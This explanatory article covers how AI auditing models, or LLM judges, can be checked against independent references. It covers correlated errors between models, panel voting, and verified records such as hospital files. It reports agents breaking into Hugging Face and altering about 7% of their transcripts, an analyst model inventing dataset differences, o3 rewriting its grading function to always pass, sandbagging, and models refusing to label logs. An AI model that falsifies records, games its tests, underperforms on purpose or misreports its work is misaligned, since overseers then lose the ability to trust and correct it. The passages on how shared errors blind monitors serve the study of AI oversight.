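# Sources of ground truth for AI auditing models that are independent of their training data

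## What an auditing model is and what its verdicts can be checked against

An auditing model is an AI system that judges whether the output or conduct of another AI system, the audited system, is correct or acceptable. Companies, researchers and government testers use auditing models to grade answers, read AI agents' logs and check reports for unsupported claims. Much of the research literature calls them "LLM judges" because the judging is done by large language models (LLMs). An auditing model can also be wrong, so its verdicts need to be checked against other evidence. If it learned mostly from the same text as the audited system, its approval may be very weak evidence that the audited system is right.

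In one large audit of this sort, in July and August 2026, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of words long. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators gave most of the reading to AI analysts running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but the snippets were hard to interpret without their context, and they had to accept much of the analysts' work without checking it.

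Wijk and colleagues describe the errors that resulted. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two datasets that it had made up. The researchers expect that there are more errors they never caught. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One write-up, for example, did not state explicitly that the conduct it described was plainly malicious and deceptive. The researchers also had no safeguard against an analyst that lied, even though GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models under investigation. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but are not confident that they would have.

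They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they did not have that time and judge that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI, so telling people to read the logs themselves is not much of a solution.

### What people delegate, and why

The most familiar job of an auditing model is grading answers. An ordinary program can compare strings when a question has one short correct answer, but most uses of a language model do not involve such questions. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) points out that users can send endlessly many prompts and get endlessly many responses, and that a small change in the prompt can change the result. No answer key lists every acceptable reply, so testers give an auditing model a rubric (a written description of what earns each score) to grade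 with.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It gives two reasons to automate grading: automated graders can handle large volumes, and they apply the same criteria to every model. The guide also warns that automation can lead testers to measure what is easy to score automatically instead of what they set out to measure. It says evaluators should validate an LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

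Reading logs is a newer job that has grown with the use of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by using tools. According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post from the UK government's AI testing body, a transcript contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its calls to tools and what the tools returned. AISI increasingly analyses transcripts alongside task scores, because a score can mislead about what a model can do. An agent may have passed by cheating, or failed because it misread the instructions. For large sets of transcripts, the International Network suggests using LLM-based scanners to look for specific behaviour such as cheating, and again suggests checking them against human labels.

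Checking reports is different because the auditing model has a source document to compare them with. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes "measurement probes" that isolate every claim in an AI system's output and compare it with the source the output cites. A language model makes the comparison using a strict rubric.

Businesses already often use AI to check AI. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by a company that sells tools for building agents, 53.3% reported using LLM judges to evaluate their agents and 59.8% reported human review. Office use is less formal. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on research by the firm GWI, which found UK business leaders using one AI to fact-check another. Of the leaders surveyed, 56% had made a major decision on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading,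 and 35% had received customer complaints as a result. Those percentages include insights that no second AI had checked, so they are evidence that checking is needed but don't measure how well AI checkers perform.

### Ground truth, references and what a model already knows

Ground truth is what is actually the case, such as what an agent did or whether a bridge design will hold. Auditors rarely know it, so they compare the audited system with a reference standard ("reference" for short), which is whatever the audit treats as the right answer. Many papers call the reference itself "ground truth", which makes errors in the reference hard to describe.

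NIST's probes check claims against the cited source, so a claim passes if the AI system faithfully repeats a mistaken source. The METR investigation relied on transcripts as its record of what the agents did, but agents had altered small parts of about 7% of them.

Sometimes an auditing model is given no reference, as when a user pastes in an essay and asks whether it is accurate. The model then uses as its reference its own stored knowledge, which is whatever it can answer from its training alone. Papers call this "parametric knowledge" because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

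The problem is that that memory comes from a shared corpus, the largely overlapping internet text on which developers train most large models. Suppose a popular misconception appears on thousands of web pages. The audited system learns it and repeats it in an essay. The auditing model learned it too, so it passes the essay. This is false agreement, in which two models accept the same false claim. Researchers have found that models share errors more often than chance would predict.

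### Hits, false alarms and substantive audits

To say how good an auditing model is, a tester needs two rates. The true positive rate is the share of faulty items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags by mistake. Take 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a fault:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |
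| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate here is 80/100, or 80%, and the false positive rate is 45/900, or 5%.

The counts are invented but the rates are realistic. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran an earlier METR test with newer models, using agent logs that human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. With the false positive rate held at 5%, the strongest auditing models caught about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do, and nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score. In one of the easy cases, OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that graded it so that it would always pass, and every auditing model labelled this reward hacking, as the human reviewers had. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs when given METR's original prompt.

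Whether those rates are good enough depends on how rare the faults are. If the same 100 faulty transcripts were among 10,000, the auditing model would still flag 80 of them, but it would also flag 5% of the 9,900 sound ones, which is 495. Only about one flag in seven would then point to a real fault. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditing models they tested are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is.

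A much worse auditing model, one that flags 5% of transcripts at random, would have the same 5% false positive rate. It would flag 5 of the 100 faulty transcripts and 45 of the 900 sound ones, so 10% of its flags would be correct. Since 10% of all the transcripts are faulty, the team would learn nothing from a flag. They would learn nothing from a pass either, because 95 of the 950 passed transcripts, again 10%, would be faulty. Yet the model would give the correct verdict on 860 of the 1,000 transcripts, and a report could truthfully call it 86% accurate.

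The quantity that exposes it is a ratio:

P(flag | fault) / P(flag | no fault)

The likelihood ratio of a flag is the chance of a flag when there is a fault, divided by the chance of a flag when there is none. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by this ratio. For the auditing model in the table, the ratio is 80/5, or 16, so a flag raises the odds of a fault from 1:9 to 16:9. For the random flagger, it is 5/5, or 1, so a flag leaves the odds unchanged.

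An audit is substantive when its verdict would probably have been different if the audited system had been faulty. A pass from the auditing model in the table is substantive, because the model would have had an 80% chance of flagging a fault. A pass from the random flagger is not, because that flagger would have passed 95% of faults too. An auditor that flags everything catches every fault, but its verdicts are not substantive either, because it would also have flagged flawless work.

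An audit can also be informative in only one direction. For example, an auditing model might flag 30% of faulty items and 1% of sound ones. Each flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 30, so its flags deserve attention. A pass is only weak evidence that an item is sound, because 70% of faulty items also pass. This matters for a developer who wants to publish a clean result, which consists of passes.

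An average rate can also hide a blind spot. Suppose the 20 missed faults in the table are exactly the ones that rest on misconceptions from the shared corpus. The overall true positive rate is still 80%, but the auditor catches none of the errors that the two models have in common.

### Three kinds of independence

In Hall and Thompson's test, human reviewers decided which transcripts were "faulty". Each of their verdicts served as a gold label, meaning a verdict on one item taken from the reference and used to check the auditing model. "Nearly all reward hacking" therefore means nearly all the reward hacking that the reviewers had labelled.

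Suppose the reviewers overlooked 20 of the 100 real faults in the table. If they overlooked them at random, about 16 would come from the 80 that the auditing model flagged and 4 from the 20 that it passed. The reviewers' labels would then include 80 faults, 64 of them flagged, so the measured true positive rate would still be 80%. The false positive rate would rise from 5% to 6.6%, because 16 correct flags would now count as false alarms. If the reviewers instead overlooked the same 20 faults as the auditing model, the number of wrong labels would be the same, but all 80 labeled faults would be flagged and the measured true positive rate would be 100%.

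The problem there was a lack of independence. A reference can be independent in several senses, and it helps to separate them because a reference can have any one without the others.

Independence of origin means that the reference did not come from the shared corpus or from a model trained on it. Suppose a developer asks fifty of its employees to say, without consulting books or the internet, whether lightning can strike the same place twice, and keeps the answers it likes. These answers have independence of origin because they are fresh human judgements. They lack independence of error, because some employees will hold the same misconception that the audited system picked up from the web, and independence of control, because the developer chose which answers to keep.

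Independence of error means that when the audited system is wrong, the reference is no more likely than usual to be wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer's clerk copies a table of atomic weights from a reliable web page that is also in the shared corpus, and makes a few typing errors. The table's source is in the corpus and the developer can edit the table, so it has neither independence of origin nor independence of control. But the typing errors are random, so they don't tend to match the audited system's mistakes. If 2% of the entries are wrong, the table will agree with, and so fail to catch, at most about 2% of the system's mistakes.

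Independence of control means that neither the audited system nor its developer can alter or select the reference. Suppose a regulator asks a language model to write the answer key for a test, then stores the test and key where the developer can't see or change them. If that model was trained on the same corpus as the audited system, the key is still likely to contain some of the same misconceptions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has begun evaluating models on blind datasets. Keeping test data secret makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test, but it doesn't correct wrong answers in the key.

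Independence of error is the property an audit needs, but it is the hardest to confirm, because checking whether a reference and a system make the same mistakes requires a better reference. Origin and control are easier to investigate. An outsider can ask who wrote the labels, what they were looking at and who could change the labels afterwards. Good answers make shared errors less likely but, as the lightning example shows, do not rule them out.

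### Where an outside reference can come from

Testers can check an auditing model's verdicts against five main kinds of reference. Verified records are documents that someone has checked against the facts they describe, such as a company's accounts after an inspector has counted the stock. Later outcomes are events or measurements that did not exist when the model answered, so they cannot have been in its training data. The members of a human panel examine each item and give their own verdicts. A formal specification is an exact description of what a correct output must satisfy, which a program such as a proof checker can test. Planted faults are errors that testers insert at known locations so they can count how many the auditing model finds.

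## Why agreement between models trained on similar data proves little

Asking a second model takes fewer resources than using any of the five kinds of reference, but agreement between models is much weaker evidence than it looks. A second model would be a good check if models made their mistakes independently. Two models that each accept one false claim in ten would then both accept the same one only once in a hundred. In practice, models fail together far more often than that.

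### How often models give the same wrong answer

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because two good models agree mostly when both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong option. The answers came from two public leaderboards, covering 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions at Hugging Face and 71 models on 14,042 questions at Stanford's Helm.

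Each Helm question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average pair matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because people who write exam questions pick wrong options that look plausible. A tempting option would attract humans too, so some of the 60% on Helm probably has nothing to do with the models' training.

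Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. An auditor relying on the models' names would have assumed they were independent.

Kim and colleagues also ran a regression to see which features of a pair of models were associated with matching errors. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also had more matching errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched an average partner's errors about 5.5 points more often.

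Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% by chance alone. The simplest version of the correction is

κ = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

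If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A κ of zero would mean no more overlap than chance. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option. The Decoder reports that they analysed more than 130 models. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. A better auditing model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but the audited system is more likely to share those that remain.

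When models share errors, a judge that has no answer key and treats its own answers as correct tends to overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and grades a model that is right on 60, made up of 55 of the judge's 80 and 5 of the 20 that the judge got wrong. Both are wrong on the other 15. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those, the judge marks 9 of them as correct, and the model scores 55 + 9 = 64 instead of 60. A model better than the judge usually scores too low, because the judge marks it wrong wherever it is right and the judge isn't.

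When Kim and colleagues used leading models as judges, each judge inflated the scores of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and marked down stronger ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade free-text answers from 39 models, again without an answer key. They also gave the models the same questions as multiple choice to measure their true accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored the smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

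### What a second opinion is worth

The models in both of those studies date from 2025 or earlier, but the arithmetic of shared error applies to any pair. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for false agreement. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

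FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. For two yes-or-no events, the covariance is the chance that both happen minus the product of their separate chances.

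Suppose the audited system accepts 10% of false claims and the auditing model accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. The most they could both accept is 5%, because the auditing model accepts no more than that. The rate of false agreement can therefore vary tenfold while both models' accuracies stay exactly the same:

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Share of the system's mistakes that the auditor misses |
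|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 22% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 29% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 50% |

An audit depends on the last column, which is the middle column divided by the system's 10% error rate. In a test on a random set of false claims, this auditing model would catch 95%, but with a correlation of 0.36, it catches only about 71% of the false claims that the audited system accepts.

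An obvious remedy is to pick an auditing model from a different family, meaning another developer's line of models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 open-weight models from five families judge fixed claims from five datasets. To compare families, they took each model's verdict from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to separate true claims from false ones.

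With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The probes made many errors, so the chance term p₁p₂ accounted for about half of all false agreement, and changing family does not reduce that half. The comparison was also confounded by two families that contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, false agreement for the second type of probe was 8.4% both within and across families. The first type still showed a gain of about one point, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only models of similar size.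 Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Family is a poor predictor of where a pair falls in that range, so an auditor would do better to measure the pair directly, which requires gold labels.

Gorbett and colleagues found that reading probes instead of the models' text answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but nearly all of the improvement came from the probes being more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers, even though two models could reach the same wrong answer by different internal routes.

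Real audits may do worse than these figures. Both models in the experiment judged claims that someone else had written, whereas an auditing model usually judges what the audited system wrote. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may correlate more in that case, but have not tested this.

### What a panel of votes is worth

Some auditors use a panel of models and take the majority verdict. The case for this goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and they vote independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the panel grows. Correlated voters violate the independence condition, and the effective number of votes measures by how much. It is the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as the panel.

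To derive it, suppose there are k judges, that each judge's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation φ. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of φσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

For n independent judges the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

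n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. On the main dataset, the judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every item, and Kohli used their majority label as the reference. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

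9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. A hundred of them would be equivalent to 2.5 independent votes, and an infinite panel to 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The loss also reduces accuracy. If the nine judges had kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, their majority verdict should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two further datasets, the best single judge beat the panel. When all nine agreed on a label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, rather than the roughly 0.02% expected from independent voting.

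Kohli estimates that human panels on the same three datasets were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The comparison favors the humans a bit, because Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the crowd, and a real panel of ten like-minded people could do worse. The reference was also the majority opinion of that same crowd. Still, the gap is large, and a study of a more realistic task found a similar result.

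*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested up to eight AI reviewers from different model families on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences. Individually, the AI reviewers' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But eight of them together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. The eight reviews combined still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Testing the AI reviewers individually would not have revealed these problems.

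The AI reviewers are compared here with recorded human judgements, which can themselves be wrong about a paper. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), the main measure of missed weaknesses also gives no credit for concerns that only the AI reviewers raised. The 33% to 47% range therefore measures how badly the panel would do as a replacement for human reviewers, but not how much it might add to their reviews.

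Newsroom America reports that after reading each other's reviews, the models gave scores that were closer together but no more consistent with the human ones. In a separate test, nine AI models acted as the final decision-maker. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews, and on 5.8% after reading human reviews. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models and discouraging conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

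Kohli tested whether better ways of combining votes could compensate for the overlap between judges. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which estimates each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement without using labels, scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple majority. This is expected, since the algorithm infers reliability from agreement and therefore overrates judges who share mistakes. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires labels, scored 72.2%. Across four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved. A method that down-weighted correlated judges closed about a fifth of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

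Changing the panel or the prompt did no better. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and left them worth 1.94 votes. Keeping only the best judge from each family left them worth 1.93. The three most correlated pairs in the panel were all judges from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603.

Voting also cannot raise accuracy past a certain limit. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a system that always returns one of its member models' answers must be wrong whenever all of them are wrong. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed one minus the rate at which they all fail together. Correlations between pairs can badly underestimate that rate. TeckNexus reports that in a test of 67 models on a set of maths problems, the pairwise correlations implied that all 67 would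 fail on 2.3% of the questions, but all 67 actually failed on 5.2%. Since the effective number of votes is calculated from pairwise correlations, it can overstate the panel's reliability on the questions that every model gets wrong.

### Finding shared mistakes without labels

All the measurements so far needed a reference to identify wrong answers. An auditor with a reference for every item would not need the auditing model, so it would be useful to estimate shared error from the verdicts alone.

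Agreement between models generally can't establish how accurate they are. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives a worked example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 papers out of 1,000, and human experts would accept 120 of the 200, so 60% of the nominations are correct. Without the experts' decisions, the pattern of nominations is equally consistent with an accuracy of 0% or 100%, unless one assumes that the reviewers err independently, which is in doubt when they were trained on similar data.

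Having experts label some of the papers helps. Suppose they check the 200 nominated papers and find that 120 are good. Among the good papers that reviewer 3 did not nominate, reviewer 1 alone nominated 30, reviewer 2 alone nominated another 30, and both nominated 6. If those two reviewers chose independently, the number of good papers that neither nominated would be 30 × 30 / 6 = 150. If they tend to like and overlook the same papers, it would be higher. So under either assumption, the three reviewers missed at least 150 good papers, which is more than they found.

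Gorbett and colleagues found a kind of shared error that can be detected without labels. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, and this can be shown without knowing which claim is false. The rate at which this happens, which they call the consistency floor, is a guaranteed minimum for the rate of false agreement.

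Checking whether models accept both a claim and its opposite misses mistakes that are self-consistent. If a model wrongly accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller", its verdicts look just like a correct answer. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, they also both accept the true claim. The check finds those 6 but misses the other 4. No other analysis of the same verdicts would find them either, because the verdicts could be identical if the claims the models wrongly accepted were true.

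How much the check finds depends on how the models tend to fail. When the models answered in text, they tended to say yes to everything, and the check caught 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. With that tendency corrected, it caught 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, after the same correction, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false.

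Comparing models' answers to a claim and its opposite can give a minimum number of shared errors, but this method probably works worst for misconceptions from the shared corpus. Two models that learned that lightning never strikes the same place twice will both accept that claim and reject its opposite, so the method will miss their error. Training models to be more consistent makes the problem worse, because the minimum falls towards zero however many errors they share. The claims also have to be true opposites. If a badly written pair contains two true statements, the method will count a mistake when two models correctly accept both.

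The probes' confidence helps somewhat in finding false claims that pass the check. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. Among the least certain 10%, about 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. A reviewer with limited time should start with the least certain claims, but would still miss the mistakes that both models make confidently.

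### Is the shared training data to blame?

The natural explanation for these shared errors is that the models were trained on the same web pages, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the errors are shared. A rival explanation is that some questions are hard for everyone, and two of the researchers who have looked at it seem to contradict each other.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) analysed records of 395 models on 27,842 test items. The median CAPA score between pairs was 0.498, which is a lot of overlap. Zinner then fitted a statistical model of the kind exam boards use to estimate how hard each item is and how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. With difficulty accounted for, the median remaining correlation between pairs was −0.018. Zinner concludes that most of the joint failure is consistent with shared difficulty. In a second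 test, with ten models and 1,500 new items, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

Kohli also adjusted for difficulty and found that it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer adjustment. Even on easy items, where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

Kohli and Zinner were measuring different things. Kohli called an item hard if people disagreed about it. Zinner estimated difficulty from the models' own results, so an item was hard if models tended to get it wrong.

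An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 items out of 1,000 depend on an outdated fact that thousands of web pages repeat, and that people who know the current fact have no trouble with them. Each model gets 90% of those items wrong and 10% of the rest, and apart from that the models err independently. Each model is then wrong on 18% of all items, and any two are both wrong on 9%. The correlation between their errors is

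(0.09 − 0.18²) / (0.18 × 0.82) = 0.39

which happens to be Kohli's figure. Zinner's method would rate those 100 items as very hard, because most models fail them, and would find almost no correlation left to explain. Kohli's method would find that people don't disagree about them, and would conclude that difficulty explains almost none of it. The cause in both cases is the same set of web pages, and neither method would have detected it. The numbers would also be identical if the 100 items had nothing to do with the web and were merely worded in a way that confuses language models.

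So shared training data could still be the cause despite Zinner's result, but Kohli's result does not establish that it is. Zinner's result also gives an auditor little reassurance, because if an item is hard for every model, the auditing model is likely to accept the audited system's mistake, whatever made the item hard.

Other evidence on why models make the same errors is mostly indirect. Kim and colleagues found more matching errors among models from the same company, but those models tend to share their fine-tuning (the later training that shapes how a model responds) as well as their data. Zinner found almost no relationship between which models failed together and who developed them. This could be because developers all trained their models on the same text, or because the questions themselves were hard.

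Some of the shared error looks more like a common habit of judging than a common false belief. On the items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 51% of the errors were false answers of "contradiction", the right label for only 16.5% of all items. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They compared ordinary LLM judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. Where one of these, Jev, was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its error, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. But on six of the seven sets of graded criteria, Jev and all the LLM judges also gave lower average marks than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the raters may have been following unwritten conventions. In that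 case, some of the "errors" would be differences in how strictly to mark. Similar fine-tuning could produce a shared strictness, though their experiment doesn't test that.

Models can also fail together because they received the same faulty input. The follow-up study *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) tested eight AI systems on repairing corrupted records. When all eight received the same corrupted version of a record instead of different ones, their average failure rate barely changed, from 59.2% to 59.9%, but the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. The study did not meet its own criteria for confirming the effect, so this result is only suggestive. Shared input matters for auditing because an auditing model often reads the same documents as the system it is checking.

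Gorbett and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, but only on their probes. They had trained both probes in each pair on the same labelled examples. When they retrained them on separate halves of the data, the correlation between errors fell by 0.043 for one type of probe and did not fall for the other, and false agreement did not change. They kept the same underlying language models.

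A proper test would train otherwise identical language models on separate bodies of text and see whether they still made the same errors. These researchers mostly compared models that developers had already trained, which differed in data, fine-tuning and ability all at once. The cause of the shared errors affects which outside reference is worth paying for. If the errors come from web text, a reference from another source should avoid most of them. But if the questions are inherently hard, a person who has never seen that text may still make the same mistakes.

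## Verified records

A record is useful to an auditor when the person who made it dealt directly with what it describes. A nurse writes down a dose while standing next to the pump, and a court clerk enters a judgment on the day the judge gives it. Neither consults the web to do this, so a misconception that two language models picked up there has no obvious way into the record. Nurses and clerks make mistakes too, but mostly for other reasons, such as haste or mistyping.

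To use a record as a reference, an auditor has to find out who made it and how, and then match a particular claim to a particular entry.

### One claim, from summary to verdict

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) describe an auditing system that compares text about a hospital patient with that patient's own file. They tested it on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised hospital records. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a short account of each patient's hospital stay from the notes.

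According to one account, a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct was intubated (had a breathing tube put into his windpipe) because his septic shock was getting worse. VeriFact used Llama to split the account into 30 claims, including this one, and to split every note in the man's file into single statements. It stored each statement with the type of note, the kind of author and the time. To check the claim, a search program then pulled out the statements closest to it in meaning.

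Two of the entries came from nursing notes, dated four days and fifteen hours before the man left hospital. Both listed a procedure as the reason for the intubation. Another entry showed that staff removed the tube shortly after he returned to intensive care. Llama then compared the claim with these entries and chose the verdict Not Supported over Supported and Not Addressed. The claim was half right, since staff had intubated him, and a check that only looked for an intubation would have passed it.

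The stored details help an auditor decide how far to trust an entry. Nurses wrote these entries on the man's first day in hospital, so they are good evidence of what happened and when, but weaker evidence of the doctors' reasons. An auditor with doubts could look for a physician's note from the same hours.

Llama had written the account, split it into claims and judged them, so it was both the auditing model and the audited system. It still caught the mistake because the nurses had supplied the reason for the intubation, and Llama only had to compare two short statements. But checking against a record doesn't remove every shared error. If Llama had misread the nurses' notes when writing the account, it might have misread them again when checking it.

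### When no record exists

The same account stated that the man had arrived vomiting. The search found no record of it, so the verdict was Not Addressed. Llama may have invented the detail, or the man may have vomited without anyone recording it. This verdict avoids counting unrecorded claims as false when they may be accurate, or as true when they may be invented.

Chung and colleagues also checked summaries by the patients' own doctors and found no matching entry for many of their claims. The doctors had talked to patients and read notes from other wards that MIMIC-III doesn't contain. An audit that treated every unmatched claim as an error would have penalized the doctors for including information missing from the records.

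A claim that the records contradict can be hard to tell from one they don't mention. VeriFact marked a claim about the man's history of heart muscle disease as Not Supported, but its stated reason was that the entries didn't mention the disease, which should have made the claim Not Addressed. Clinicians also had trouble with this distinction. On claims from the AI-written accounts, they agreed with one another 88.5% of the time overall, but only 34.0% of the time on claims that at least one of them had marked Not Supported. Some of that drop is automatic, because selecting those claims leaves out every claim that the clinicians all gave one of the other labels. Even so, the human labels were least reliable on the possible faults, which are what an audit is meant to find.

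VeriFact's best configuration agreed with the clinicians' final labels on 92.7% of sentences from the AI-written accounts. Most of those sentences were supported by the file, so a checker could score well overall while judging the rest badly.

"Not Addressed" can also mean that the search missed a relevant entry. VeriFact's verdicts improved as it retrieved more entries, and were still improving at 50 per claim, the most the researchers' hardware could handle. VeriFact also checks only the claims in a text, so it cannot detect important omissions.

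### How often official records are wrong

VeriFact treats everything in a patient's file as true, but Chung and colleagues warn that files contain misdiagnoses and outdated passages that staff have copied from one note to the next. Even after a doctor writes a new note correcting an error, the old note stays in the file, where VeriFact's search can still find it.

Death certificates show how inaccurate an official record can be. *Completing Death Certificates in Hospital Setting* compared certificates from Dutch hospitals with the patients' medical files. It found major discrepancies over the cause of death in 26.8% of cases, and 3.1% of the certificates recorded an unnatural death as natural. Only 4.5% of the certificates were correct in every respect, though this counts paperwork faults as errors.

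*The Final Diagnosis* found major errors, by international guidelines, in 74.8% of 1,147 death certificates from a hospital in North India. In 9.8% of the certificates, the doctor's cause of death conflicted with the autopsy's. A badly completed form can still name the right disease, so an auditor has to decide which error rate applies to the claim being checked.

Suppose an auditor grades AI systems against a register in which 27% of the death certificates give the wrong cause. A system that always named the true cause would score 73%, while one that repeated the certificates would score 100%.

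Missing entries and wrong entries affect an audit differently. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* compared the doses of continuous infusions in a hospital's electronic records with recordings made at the bedside. For the average patient, only about 31% of the doses matched, both in the table of doses ordered and in the table of doses given. But 175 of the 199 errors in the table of doses given were missing entries, while 97 of the 208 errors in the table of orders were wrong doses. An auditor relying on the table of doses given would often be unable to check a claim, and one relying on the table of orders would more often reach a wrong verdict.

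People can catch some of the errors in records about them. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access*, a review of research on patients who read their own files, cites a study in which 17% of 8,648 patients and parents found a mistake. According to the review, however, "error" has no fixed meaning here and can include a spelling mistake.

### Whether the system has already seen the record

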